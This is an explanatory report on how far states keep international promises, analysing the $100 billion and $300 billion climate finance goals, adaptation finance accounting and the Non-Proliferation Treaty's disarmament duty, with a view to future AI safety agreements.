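# How far states keep their promises on climate finance and nuclear disarmament, and what this means for AI agreements

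## What an implementation gap is and how it is measured

An implementation gap is the difference between what the parties to an agreement promised to do and what they had done by the agreed date. States keep many of their agreements, but they have met some of their best-known promises late, in part or not at all. Developed countries set a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries deal with climate change. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly expressed "serious concern" that they had not yet met it, in a resolution quoted at the start of the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). Under Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states promised to negotiate towards nuclear disarmament. The five states that the treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, France and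 the United Kingdom) all still have them.

Since 2023, governments and companies have made promises about the safety of artificial intelligence, and some people want a binding treaty on it. The value of such a treaty depends partly on how far states carry out the agreements they sign, and there are several ways to mismeasure this.

### From a leader's statement to a national budget

Most international promises begin as a pledge, a public statement by one government of what it intends to do. A president can make one in a speech without anyone else's approval. A pledge is usually not legally binding, and the next president can drop it.

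Diplomats then turn pledges into a common text, either a treaty or a decision of a conference. A treaty binds the states that join it, while a conference decision usually does not. However, the International Court of Justice held that decisions of the yearly climate conferences can create binding duties where the treaty provides for that, and that other decisions may count as agreements on how to interpret the treaty. Diplomats also weaken promises during drafting, for example by changing "shall" to "should", a firm date to "as soon as possible", or a duty on each country to a goal for all of them jointly.

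After signing a treaty, a state joins it by ratifying it, which means formally accepting it as binding. In many countries this needs a vote in the legislature, and no rule obliges a state to ratify what it has signed. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala 2000) noted that the United States had signed the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity but not ratified it. A state that has joined can also leave, as the United States has twice left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Conference decisions, such as the one that set the $100 billion goal, do not need ratification. They are therefore quicker to adopt, but the legislators who must later fund the promise never voted for it.

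The last step happens within each country, and its form depends on the promise. Climate finance needs money in the national budget, usually every year. A limit on pollution needs a law that binds private firms, and inspectors to enforce it. Disarmament needs an order to the armed forces and then years of dismantling. The people who decide at this stage (finance ministers, legislators, generals) mostly took no part in the negotiations, and a ten-year promise has to last through several elections. A government can also pass the law and set up the agency but still miss the target.

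### Weak terms and broken terms

An implementation gap arises when the parties to an agreement fail to carry out its terms. When the terms themselves are weaker than the aims the parties declared, climate negotiators often call the shortfall an ambition gap instead.

Weak terms come largely from the need for consent. Within a country, a majority can impose a speed limit on the minority, but an international rule, with few exceptions, binds only the states that have accepted it. Raustiala argues that this pushes negotiations towards consensus or near-consensus. Under a consensus rule, any party can veto a decision by objecting, so the text moves towards what the most reluctant party will accept. Scholars call this the "slowest boat" problem. Negotiators can avoid it by writing a stricter text and letting reluctant states stay out until they are ready, but then the rule does not cover the states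 whose conduct it most needs to change.

Climate policy offers an unusually clear measurement of both shortfalls. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 contained numerical emission limits for a list of mostly industrialised states. The Paris Agreement has no such list. Its parties share an aim, to hold warming well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C, and each country writes its own plan for contributing to it. Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adds the plans up. In its 2025 edition, as Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, reported, full delivery of the plans that do not depend on outside help would still leave emissions in 2030 about 20 billion tonnes above the level for 1.5°C. Policies then in force would leave them a further 5 billion tonnes above the plans. (The unit is tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the world emitted 57.7 billion of them in 2024.)

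On those numbers, roughly four-fifths of the gap to 1.5°C comes from plans that are too weak and one-fifth from failure to carry them out. For 2°C the split is 12 to 5, so weak plans still account for most of the gap. These are projections for a future year and so less certain than a record of past conduct, but they suggest that looking only for broken promises would miss most of the problem. Negotiators can also shrink the implementation gap by asking less of every party, but this widens the ambition gap and does not reduce the total shortfall.

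### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance means acting as an agreement requires. Effectiveness is the change the agreement causes, compared with what would have happened without it. The two can differ widely, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose three countries share a lake, and each discharges 100 tonnes of phosphate into it a year. Cheaper machinery will cut each country's annual discharge to 80 tonnes by 2030, with or without a treaty. The countries could sign a soft treaty that limits each of them to 85 tonnes, or a strict one that limits each to 50. Under the strict treaty, they would try hard and reach 60.

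| | Limit per country | Discharge without a treaty | Discharge with the treaty | Implementation gap per country | Effect per country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft treaty | 85 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict treaty | 50 | 80 | 60 | 10 | 20 |

Everyone complies with the soft treaty, but it changes nothing. The strict treaty leaves everyone in breach, even though the lake receives 60 tonnes less each year than it would without the treaty.

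Raustiala gives real examples of states complying with treaties that did little to change their behavior. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at about what the whaling industry wanted to catch anyway, so compliance was nearly perfect on paper and the quotas protected almost no whales. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures, so some of the reported compliance was false. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, their factories polluted less, and those states came into full compliance with many environmental treaties by accident. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is partly a similar case. Many of its members had no nuclear weapons and no plans to build any, so their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty restrained them.

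A rule can also change behavior when it is not fully obeyed. Los Angeles has failed for decades to meet the standards of the US Clean Air Act, but its smog exceeded the federal limit on an estimated 60 or fewer days in 1999, down from as many as 180 days a year in the late 1980s. Most drivers break speed limits, but the limits still slow them down. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% within months.

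Montana was a natural experiment, in which one rule changed and most other things stayed the same. International agreements rarely allow this. The usual substitute is a counterfactual, a reasoned guess at what states would have done without the agreement, which is open to dispute. Tandon and Keating reported that UNEP gives the Paris Agreement a "pivotal" role in lowering projected warming this century from just under 4°C under 2015 policies to 2.8°C under 2025 policies. But solar and wind power also spread faster over those years than even optimistic forecasts. Some of that growth would have happened without the agreement and some may have happened because of it, so the agreement's share of the reduction in projected warming is unknown.

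Ranking countries by compliance alone can therefore be very misleading. UNEP's 2025 projections showed Turkey and Russia cutting emissions faster than they had pledged, and the United Kingdom and Canada falling short of their plans. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London and a lead author of the UNEP reports, pointed out that countries on track to meet their targets have typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would achieve anyway.

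The meaning of *effective* varies across the literature. In Raustiala's article and in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (2014), it means "changed a state's behaviour", but *Varieties of Effectiveness* also treats compliance itself as one sense of the word.

### Choices that decide how large a gap looks

Even when two analysts use the same definitions, they can report very different gaps for the same agreement because they measure at different times. Countries had to file new climate plans by February 2025, and 95% of them missed the deadline. By October 2026, about a third had still not filed. Such a delay may matter little for a planning document, but it matters more for an annual sum of money, because donors who reach the yearly figure two years late still owe the shortfall from the years they missed. An analyst who looks only at the year they reached it will overlook that shortfall.

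The baseline, meaning the level from which or against which analysts measure, can also change. In its 2026 edition, UNEP dropped pathways that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, because decades of slow action had put them out of reach. It now compares pledges with a path on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a repost of UNEP's own summary, gives the 2035 gap against both paths. If countries carry out their plans in full, including the parts that depend on outside support, the gap is 16 billion tonnes against the new path and would have been 25 billion against the old one with the same pledges. Rogelj stressed that the smaller number is not a sign of progress, because the benchmark itself had got worse. The pledges still fall far short of the easier path. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that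 they would cut emissions by 11–15% from 2025 levels by 2035, while the path requires 45%.

The measured gap also depends on what is counted. Global emissions fell very slightly in 2025 if the total includes forests and land use, where emissions dropped by about half a billion tonnes, but emissions from fossil fuels rose. In climate finance, a $100 million loan on easy terms may be equivalent to a gift of only $30 million, and the donor can report either number. A count of nuclear warheads may include only those on missiles and at bomber bases, or also those in storage and those awaiting dismantlement.

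Which countries are counted can matter just as much, because a group's measured compliance improves when a country that was breaking its promise leaves. When UNEP prepared its 2025 report, the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement and was far from delivering its plan. Its departure, due in January 2026, would reduce the world's implementation gap for 2030 by about 2 billion tonnes, because the American plan would no longer be counted. The emissions gap, between all remaining plans and the temperature goal, would grow by the same amount.

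Collective goals make the measurement even harder. Suppose the three lake countries had agreed on a combined limit of 150 tonnes, without dividing it into national shares, and ended at 40, 60 and 80. The group has missed its goal by 30 tonnes. Whether the country at 80 is to blame depends on whether fair shares follow population, wealth or past pollution. The agreement doesn't specify this, so each government can plausibly claim that it did its part. The $100 billion climate finance goal was also collective, with no agreed national shares.

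### A duty to try and a duty to achieve

Lawyers distinguish an obligation of result, which requires a state to bring something about, from an obligation of conduct, which requires it to make a proper effort. In a 2025 advisory opinion, which is not itself binding, the International Court of Justice found that each party to the Paris Agreement has an obligation of result to prepare, communicate and maintain a climate plan, and an obligation of conduct to carry it out. A country that files no plan has therefore breached its obligation whatever its reasons, but one that files a plan and misses its own target may not have broken the law if it tried hard enough.

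The Court stressed that a duty to try is still demanding. A state under such a duty must act with due diligence and use all the means at its disposal, and on climate the judges called the standard "stringent". They also thought the distinction between duties to try and duties to achieve a result was not strict, since some duties have features of both, and they declined to rank one kind as heavier than the other. A duty to achieve a result can be light if the result is trivial. The judges added that national plans, taken together, must be capable of achieving the agreement's aims. By UNEP's figures they are not, but a collective shortfall does not show which states are responsible, and the Court did not pass judgment on any particular state.

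Missing a target and breaching a legal duty are therefore different findings that need different evidence. Statistics can show whether a state met its target. Judging its effort means examining the laws it passed, the money it set aside and how seriously it enforced its own rules, then deciding what it could reasonably have done. A state might meet its target because of a recession, leaving no implementation gap, and still have neglected its duty to try. Article VI obliges states to pursue negotiations in good faith, so the number of warheads left in the world is not enough to determine whether the nuclear-weapon states have honoured it.

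### Why climate finance and nuclear disarmament

Both promises are decades old, so there is a record of how states have acted on them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, and developed countries first accepted a treaty duty to help pay for climate action in 1992. Both are also well documented, climate finance through donor reports and independent tallies of the money, and disarmament through treaty declarations, review conferences and outside estimates of arsenals.

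Promises on climate finance and on disarmament differ in what they ask governments to give up. Climate finance requires money, which a state can pay in instalments, late or in part, and a donor that pays is in little danger if another does not. Disarmament affects security, because a state that gives up weapons while a rival secretly keeps its own may be in real danger. Fear and secrecy therefore matter in a way they do not with aid budgets. Raustiala compared environmental treaties with intellectual property law on the supposition that some causes of compliance do not depend on an agreement's subject. If promises about money and about weapons share a weakness, that supposition gains some support, and it is reasonable to look for the same weakness in an AI agreement.

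Climate finance and nuclear disarmament are both known for their shortfalls, so these two cases alone cannot show how often states keep their promises. That requires comparing them with agreements that states largely carried out, such as the Montreal Protocol, which phased out most ozone-destroying chemicals, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which governments destroyed their declared stocks of chemical weapons.

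## The $100 billion a year climate finance goal, 2009 to 2025

Heads of government set the climate finance goal in Copenhagen in December 2009, at the yearly conference of countries that belong to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty. In the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), developed countries "commit to a goal of mobilizing jointly" $100 billion a year by 2020 for the needs of developing countries. The Accord tied the money to "meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation", which donors could read as a condition that recipients cut emissions and report openly on those cuts.

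The full conference never adopted the Accord. Its decision merely "takes note" of the text, so the pledge at first belonged only to the governments that supported the Accord. A year later, in Cancún, the parties put the goal into a formal conference decision in almost the same words. In Paris in 2015, developed countries said they intended to continue the goal through 2025, and the parties planned a new goal for later years.

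### What the pledge left open

Developed countries made the pledge "jointly", so no country had a set share of the sum. It was also unclear which countries had to contribute, because the Paris Agreement does not define "developed countries". The main tally is by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that has tracked the goal since 2015 at the donors' request. The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024*, published in May 2026, covers the donors listed in the 1992 treaty, all other EU members, Liechtenstein and Monaco. It leaves out wealthy states such as Qatar and Singapore, which the treaty does not class as industrialised.

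The Accord also left open what counts towards the total. The commitment was to mobilise money, which is broader than giving it, and the Accord allowed for "a wide variety of sources, public and private". A government could therefore count a grant, a loan on market terms or a private investment that it had helped to bring about. In 2018 the parties agreed rules for reporting climate finance. The OECD's *Climate Finance and the USD 100 Billion Goal* (2020) lists the instruments that countries can report under those rules, which include grants, loans on soft or market terms, equity, guarantees and insurance. The rules did not fix how much of each should count towards the $100 billion.

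The third gap concerns the phrase "new and additional", which dates from the 1992 treaty. The Accord used it for climate funding in general and for a smaller promise of about $30 billion over 2010–2012, but not in the sentence that sets the $100 billion goal. No later text set a baseline for judging what counts as new. Suppose a government with an aid budget of $1 billion moves $200 million of it from schools to flood defences. Its climate finance rises by $200 million, but developing countries as a group receive no more money than before. The $200 million is new compared with last year's climate spending but not compared with last year's aid.

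Such shifts are hard to rule out, because most donors compile their climate figures from their aid records, so the same dollar can count as both aid and climate finance. The OECD's categories include no test of additionality. Pettinotti, Colenbrander and colleagues (2025) applied a strict test in *A fair share of climate finance?*, a report for the London think tank ODI Global. They asked whether a country met the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income as aid and then paid its fair share of climate finance on top. The five donors they ranked as leaders (Denmark, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden) all passed.

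### The yearly totals

The OECD counts four kinds of finance. Bilateral public finance goes from a donor government's agencies to a developing country. Multilateral public finance goes through climate funds and development banks, such as the World Bank. Export credits are official loans, guarantees and insurance that help a donor's firms sell abroad, here mostly for renewable energy. Mobilised private finance is private investment that the OECD credits to a public intervention. The figures to 2022 come from the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2022* (2024), and Argus Media's *Rich nations beat $100bn climate finance goal in 2023-4* (2026) gives the breakdown for 2023 and 2024.

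| Year | Bilateral public | Multilateral public | Export credits | Mobilised private | Total ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 22.5 | 15.5 | 1.6 | 12.8 | 52.4 |
| 2014 | 23.1 | 20.4 | 1.6 | 16.7 | 61.8 |
| 2015 | 25.9 | 16.2 | 2.5 | no figure | no figure |
| 2016 | 28.0 | 18.9 | 1.5 | 10.1 | 58.5 |
| 2017 | 27.0 | 27.1 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 71.6 |
| 2018 | 32.0 | 30.5 | 2.7 | 14.7 | 79.9 |
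| 2019 | 28.7 | 34.7 | 2.6 | 14.4 | 80.4 |
| 2020 | 31.4 | 36.9 | 1.9 | 13.1 | 83.3 |
| 2021 | 34.5 | 38.7 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 89.6 |
| 2022 | 41.0 | 50.6 | 2.4 | 21.9 | 115.9 |
| 2023 | 50.2 | 54.1 | 5.6 | 22.9 | 132.8 |
| 2024 | 43.9 | 57.7 | 4.6 | 30.5 | 136.7 |

(The OECD changed its method for private finance in 2015, so the totals for 2013 and 2014 are not comparable with the later ones.)

Climate finance grew quickly until 2018 and then stalled. In November 2020 the OECD calculated that the total had to rise by 13% a year in 2019 and 2020 to reach the goal on time. It rose by less than 1% in 2019 and less than 4% in 2020. Donors missed the goal by $16.7 billion in 2020 and $10.4 billion in 2021, and first passed it in 2022, two years late.

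The total rose by $26.3 billion in 2022. Development banks and the private investment credited to them accounted for $16.5 billion of that increase. These banks take capital from their member governments and borrow much more on the financial markets, so they can increase their lending without a new vote in each donor's parliament every year. Between 2020 and 2024 the total grew by $53.4 billion. Bilateral money, the part closest to national budgets, made up less than a quarter of that growth.

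Of the $136.7 billion in 2024, $101.6 billion was public money, $30.5 billion was private and $4.6 billion was export credits. Public money alone was above $100 billion in both 2023 and 2024, at least by the OECD's count.

Whether the later surpluses make up for the missed years is a matter of judgement. Climate finance averaged about $112 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, argued that the 2022 surplus "goes some way towards making up for the two year delay" (OECD, 2024). The surplus does offset some of the earlier shortfall, but any recipient that had planned projects around the money from 2020 still had to wait. The figures are also not adjusted for inflation, so $100 billion in 2022 bought less than the $100 billion promised in 2009.

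The OECD does not expect to have data for 2025, the goal's last year, before 2027. Under the Paris Agreement's reporting rules, figures on bilateral finance appear three to four years after the year they describe. To publish sooner, the OECD asks donors for advance data. For its 2026 report, it had to estimate one donor's bilateral finance for 2023 and 2024 from aid statistics. Recipients therefore did not learn until May 2024 that donors had met the goal in 2022, and they learned the results for 2023 and 2024 only after the goal had expired.

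### What a loan is worth

The largest dispute about these totals is over how to count loans. The OECD counts them at face value, meaning the full amount lent. The alternative is to count only the grant equivalent, the part of a loan that amounts to a gift.

Take a donor that lends $100 million for twelve years at 3% interest, with the whole sum due at the end. The donor has to borrow the money itself, and the recipient might default, so a rate that covered both costs would be 6%. The recipient will pay $3 million a year in interest and return the $100 million in the twelfth year. Money received later is worth less, and at a discount rate of 6% the interest payments are worth about $25 million today and the final repayment about $50 million. The donor thus expects to get back $75 million in today's value and gives away $25 million. In general:

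grant element = 1 − (present value of repayments ÷ face value)

The grant element of this loan is 25%, so its grant equivalent is $25 million. If the donor reports the loan at face value, it reports $100 million, the same as for a gift of that size. These terms are not unusual. Concessional climate loans, which have more generous terms than market loans, had an average grant element of 25.5% for France in 2023 and 24.0% for Germany in 2024, according to *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, a study for the charity Oxfam by Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026).

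A loan's grant element depends on the discount rate. The OECD sets the rate for aid loans by the borrower's income: 6% for upper-middle-income countries, 7% for lower-middle-income ones and 9% for the poorest. At these rates, the same loan would have a grant element of 25%, 32% or 43%. Kowalzig and colleagues consider the OECD's rates too high and instead use each donor's actual borrowing cost plus a margin for default. Their method lowers the average grant element of Japan's concessional loans in 2024 from 69.7% to 41.9%. The two methods' results differed more before market interest rates rose towards the OECD's fixed rates.

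Donors make a second adjustment for projects that are only partly about climate. If the $100 million loan pays for a road with better drainage, the donor can mark climate as a "significant" secondary objective. Most donors then count 30% to 50% of the project, according to an OECD (2024) survey of its members, but some count all of it. Depending on the share counted, a donor would report $30 million, $50 million or $100 million for the same road. The grant equivalents are $7.5 million, $12.5 million and $25 million.

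Kowalzig and colleagues applied both adjustments to the OECD's database of climate-related development projects. They generally counted 30% of a bilateral project's funding in their low estimate and up to 50% in their high estimate if climate was a secondary objective, and 85% and up to 100% if it was the main objective. They accepted the development banks' own figures for climate content. They then counted grants in full and loans at their grant equivalent, and excluded equity, guarantees, export credits and mobilised private finance. They estimate $31–42.5 billion for 2023 and $32.5–44.5 billion for 2024, when the reported total was $136.7 billion, at least three times as much. Oxfam's estimates for earlier years are also far below the reported totals. For 2020, Clean Energy Wire reported an Oxfam figure of at most $24.5 billion, compared with the OECD's $83.3 billion.

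The OECD defends its accounting as "robust" and consistent with the 2018 reporting rules. Its method is stricter than critics sometimes suggest. It leaves out coal projects, private investment that no donor helped bring about, and money that developing countries provide to each other. It also credits developed countries with only part of the development banks' climate finance. In 2024 the banks provided $71.3 billion of public climate finance, of which the OECD attributed $50.5 billion to developed countries and the rest to the banks' other members.

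Oxfam accepts that the OECD's figures follow the method developed countries agreed for measuring the goal, but objects that they do not show the donors' financial effort. The wording of the 2009 promise favours the OECD, because leaders promised to "mobilise" money and expressly included private sources. Oxfam's estimate is much closer to what donors gave up.

Donor effort is also an incomplete measure, because a loan can help the borrower without costing the lender anything. The Oxfam researchers estimate that loans from the World Bank's main lending arm had an average grant element of −4.6% in 2024, which means the bank could expect a small profit on them. But development banks borrow cheaply and can usually offer better terms than a poor country would get on the market. Counting such a loan as zero leaves out this benefit, though the benefit is much smaller than the loan's face value.

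### Who received the money

Low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, or 7% of the total. According to the OECD, their funding had peaked at $11.1 billion in 2022 and fallen to $8.4 billion in 2023, even though the total rose by $17 billion that year. Lower-middle-income countries received the largest share, 39%, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth. These shares are slightly uncertain because donors report some regional projects without assigning them to a country. Such projects accounted for 18% of the money in 2022.

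Developing countries received little climate finance per person, an average of $25 a year from 2016 to 2022. The least developed countries, a UN category that includes most low-income states, received $16. Small island states received $96, largely because they have few inhabitants.

Private finance widens the difference in funding between country income groups. Investors look for projects that can pay them back. Between 2016 and 2024, energy projects attracted 41% of mobilised private finance, while only 3% of the total went to low-income countries. When donors rely more on private money to reach a target, a smaller share of the finance is likely to go to the poorest countries.

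Loans made up 67% of public climate finance in 2024 ($68.5 billion) and grants 29% ($29.7 billion). The loan share was 52% in 2013 and 74% in 2018. Kowalzig and colleagues argue that counting loans at face value gives donors a reason to lend, since a loan earns the same credit as a grant of the same size and costs much less. This could explain the rise in lending before 2020, but so could the growth of the development banks, which mostly make loans, and the two causes are difficult to separate.

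Low-income countries were partly protected from this because grants made up about 65% of their public climate finance between 2016 and 2024. Not all vulnerable countries had this protection. More than half of the climate finance for the least developed countries came as loans, according to *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*, by Eurodad, a European network of groups that campaign on debt. Only about a quarter of multilateral loans were on concessional terms.

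### Why the money came late

Because the goal had no national shares, researchers at ODI worked out their own. They divide the $100 billion among the 23 donors listed in the 1992 treaty by three measures with equal weight: national income (ability to pay), carbon dioxide emissions since 1990 (responsibility) and population. Pettinotti and colleagues then compare each share with the public finance that the country provided, at face value. These are their 2023 results for some of the larger donors:

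| Country | Fair share ($ billion) | Provided ($ billion) | Portion of fair share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 44.7 | 18.4 | 41% |
| Japan | 10.6 | 22.3 | 210% |
| Germany | 8.2 | 14.4 | 175% |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 6.1 | 104% |
| France | 5.3 | 12.0 | 226% |
| Italy | 4.7 | 3.4 | 73% |
| Canada | 4.3 | 3.4 | 79% |
| Australia | 3.0 | 1.7 | 56% |

The United States was $26 billion short of its share in 2023, by far the largest shortfall, though down from over $30 billion in 2022. It paid 32% of its share in 2022, as Creamer Media (2024) reported from an earlier edition. In ODI's first paper on fair shares, the share paid was under 20%, and the United States provided less than France, Germany, Japan or the United Kingdom. The whole group missed the goal by $16.7 billion in 2020 and $10.4 billion in 2021, so if the American shortfall in those years was close to $30 billion,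 full payment by the United States alone would have met the goal on time.

The ranking depends on debatable choices. Japan and France rank well partly because they lend so much, and they can expect to recover much of that money. The ODI table also leaves out private finance, which the United States is good at mobilising. If we assume private investors cover $20 billion of the goal, the American share drops to about $36 billion, and the United States paid about half of that. Counting emissions from before 1990 would also change the shares. But the American economy is larger than those of Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom combined, so few plausible formulas would give the United States a small share.

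The same editions blamed the miss in 2020 largely on the lack of individual accountability. This seems right, but assigned shares might not have solved the problem. Some countries paid more than twice their share without being required to, and the group passed the goal in 2022, still without assigned shares. If the United States had been asked in 2009 to accept a share of $45 billion, its government might well have refused to sign, or Congress might not have funded it. The fund under the Montreal Protocol does assign shares to its donors, but its budgets are far smaller.

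Yearly budgets also meant that a new government could cut the public money. American climate finance rose under President Biden, by just over $4 billion in 2023 alone. President Trump cut foreign aid heavily after returning to office in 2025. Pettinotti and colleagues estimate the loss of bilateral climate finance from the American retreat at around $11 billion. They also list twelve donors, including Germany, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, that announced aid cuts in 2024 and 2025.

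Despite these cuts, donors may still have met the goal in 2025, its final year. Oxfam (2025) projected that public climate finance could fall to $73–79 billion that year. If private finance and export credits stayed at their 2024 level of about $35 billion, the total would be $108–114 billion, even with roughly a quarter less public money than in 2024.

### Explanations, complaints and trust

Donor governments cite their debts and tight budgets, and European governments also cite the cost of rearming. They have argued that private investors should provide more of the money and that countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, which have grown richer but still count as developing, should contribute too. Colenbrander, one of the ODI researchers, compared countries by income and past emissions per person and found a case for adding Israel, Qatar and Singapore as donors. A wider group of donors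 might help in future, but the lack of one does not explain the delay, because the countries that made the 2009 pledge had promised the full amount themselves.

The shortfall was partly due to private finance not growing as hoped. Mobilised private finance was $14.5 billion in 2017 and $14.4 billion in 2021, so all the growth in climate finance between those years came from public sources, and the total rose slowly. The OECD attributes the difficulty of mobilising private money to political risk, weak regulation, the cost of vetting projects and the small size of many of them. It also attributes it to development agencies mostly lending to governments and having limited experience of working with private investors.

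Recipients object to the form of the money as much as to the delay. Developing countries have long asked for grants, arguing that loans add to their debts. Mohamed Adow, director of the Nairobi think tank Power Shift Africa, called it "a total scandal" that rich countries profit from loans to poor ones for a problem the rich had caused (*Rich nations topped $100bn climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024*, a news agency story carried by eNCA). Sehr Raheja of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi told Down To Earth that a two-year delay was "significant" and undermined trust, and that the terms of the finance added to the concern.

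There is a good deal of testimony that missing the goal damaged trust in later talks. Pettinotti and colleagues concluded that the pledge's collective form let some countries sidestep their responsibilities every year, and that this "corroded trust" in the climate negotiations. Cormann said in 2024 that exceeding the goal "should help build trust", which suggests that the donors' side also saw a need to build it. The dispute over loans continued in the talks on a successor goal, where the quality of the finance became a prominent issue alongside the amount.

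Most of this evidence is statements by people with a stake in the outcome, and none of it separates the effect of the missed deadline from the effects of older disputes over who should pay for climate change. The damage did not stop the parties from agreeing in 2024 to a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, which developing countries called insufficient. In May 2026 Murat Kurum, the Turkish minister due to chair that year's climate conference, promised to hold donors accountable for it.

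## The $300 billion climate finance goal and the adaptation targets

Parties to the Paris Agreement set the successor to the $100 billion goal in November 2024, at a conference in Baku, Azerbaijan, that ran past its scheduled end. Developed countries first proposed $200 billion a year, then $250 billion, and then accepted $300 billion, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Climate Change. Fortune (2024) reported that the least developed countries had asked for $220 billion a year for themselves alone.

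In the agreed text, UNFCCC's *New collective quantified goal on climate finance* (2024), the parties set a goal of at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, "with developed country Parties taking the lead". They also called on "all actors" to raise the total from all public and private sources to at least $1.3 trillion a year by 2035, without making anyone in particular responsible for that sum. According to Global Issues' *COP31* (2026), an assessment discussed at the 2026 conference suggested that, on current trends, finance would fall $840 billion short of the $1.3 trillion.

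### What changed from the 2009 goal

| | 2009 goal | 2024 goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | $100 billion a year by 2020, later extended to 2025 | At least $300 billion a year by 2035 |
| Who pays | Developed countries, "jointly" | Developed countries "taking the lead", others voluntarily |
| National shares | None | None |
| Sources | Public and private, bilateral and multilateral, alternative | The same |
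| Development banks | The OECD counts only the part it attributes to developed countries | Parties intend to count all of the banks' climate finance |
| Loans and grants | No rule on how much of a loan counts | No rule, though the parties acknowledge a need for grants |
| Tracking | OECD tally since 2015, at the donors' request | UN committee reports every two years from 2028, review in 2030 |

The Baku text fixed some of the earlier goal's defects. The full conference adopted the new goal from the start, which it had not done with the 2009 pledge. A UN committee that includes both donors and recipients will now report on progress. The parties also settled one argument about who may contribute by encouraging developing countries to give voluntarily and stating that doing so would not change any country's status as a recipient. China can therefore have its money counted without becoming a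 donor with a duty to pay.

The goal still assigns no country a share, which is its largest defect. The new wording is arguably weaker than the old on this point, because the old wording made developed countries responsible for the whole sum. In 2024 all the parties set the $300 billion goal together and gave developed countries the lead, but did not specify how much of it those countries must provide. If the total in 2035 is $250 billion, developed countries can say that others should have given more. The *COP30 Report* by the Wuppertal Institut, a German research institute, noted that holding developed countries accountable for their share remained a challenge.

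The text also has no test for whether money is "new and additional" and no yearly milestones before 2035. The first progress report, in 2028, will use figures for 2025 and 2026. If finance stagnates early in the period, as it did in 2019, recipients may again learn of it years later.

### How much growth the goal requires

To rise from $136.7 billion in 2024 to $300 billion in 2035, climate finance has to grow at a yearly rate *g* such that:

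136.7 × (1 + *g*)^11 = 300

This gives growth of about 7.4% a year. Climate finance grew by an average of about 11% a year between 2016 and 2024, but by only 3% in 2024.

The parties did not adjust the $300 billion goal for inflation, so rising prices make it easier to meet and less valuable. At 2.5% inflation a year, $300 billion in 2035 would buy what about $229 billion bought in 2024. At that rate, meeting the goal would more than double climate finance in nominal terms but raise its purchasing power by only 67%, or 4.8% a year.

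The wider counting rules also make the goal easier to reach. In 2024 the OECD left out $20.8 billion of development bank finance, and about $6.7 billion of private investment mobilised by the banks and climate funds, because it attributed these sums to developing countries. The parties now intend to count the banks' climate finance in full. Adding both sums would raise the 2024 total to about $164 billion and reduce the growth needed to 5.6% a year, or about 3% after inflation. This accounting change would close about a sixth of the gap to $300 billion without any additional finance.

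Development banks could then supply most of the money. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026), an overview by an American environmental group, reports that the banks have together pledged to provide $120 billion a year in public climate finance and mobilise a further $65 billion in private finance by 2030. All $185 billion could count towards the goal, leaving $115 billion to come from other sources. In 2024 those sources (bilateral finance, climate funds, export credits and private money that the banks had not mobilised) provided about $69 billion. The banks' climate finance for low- and middle-income countries rose 21% in 2025 to a record $103 billion, so their part of the goal looks achievable. But meeting the goal mainly through their loans would do little to address recipients' complaints about debt.

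The measured total will also depend on which data are used. The banks' own reports imply about $85 billion of climate finance in 2024, compared with $71.3 billion in the OECD's figures. The Baku text directs the UN committee to use all relevant sources but does not specify which figure should prevail.

### The promise to double adaptation finance by 2025

Adaptation finance pays for measures to cope with the effects of climate change, such as sea walls and drought-resistant crops. These projects offer investors lower returns than clean energy, so they depend heavily on public money. At the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, the parties urged developed countries to provide at least twice as much adaptation finance by 2025 as they did in 2019.

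This promise was much easier to measure than the $100 billion goal, because it had a baseline year and covered only public money. The OECD counted $18.8 billion in 2019, which makes the target $37.6 billion, though many people round it to $40 billion.

Public adaptation finance was about $31.8 billion in 2024. To meet the Glasgow promise, it had to rise by another $5.8 billion, or 18%, in 2025, after growing by about 11% a year since 2019. Total adaptation finance reached $34.7 billion in 2024, only $2.9 billion short of the target, but that total includes about $3 billion of private investment, which the promise does not cover. Including private money in both the baseline and the result would leave the gap close to $5.8 billion, because private adaptation finance had also doubled, from $1.5 billion to $3 billion.

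Adaptation's share of total climate spending also fell, from 34% in 2020 to about 25% in 2023 and 2024, while most of the new money went to cutting emissions.

Donors may still have met the target. NRDC reports that the development banks' adaptation finance rose by 31% in 2025 to $35 billion, of which about $25 billion is attributable to developed countries. Bilateral adaptation finance was $14.5 billion in 2024. If it held steady in 2025, it and the $25 billion would total nearly $40 billion. If it fell by 23%, as total foreign aid did that year, they would total about $36 billion and miss the target, unless the UN climate funds made up the difference. The OECD plans to publish the figures in 2027.

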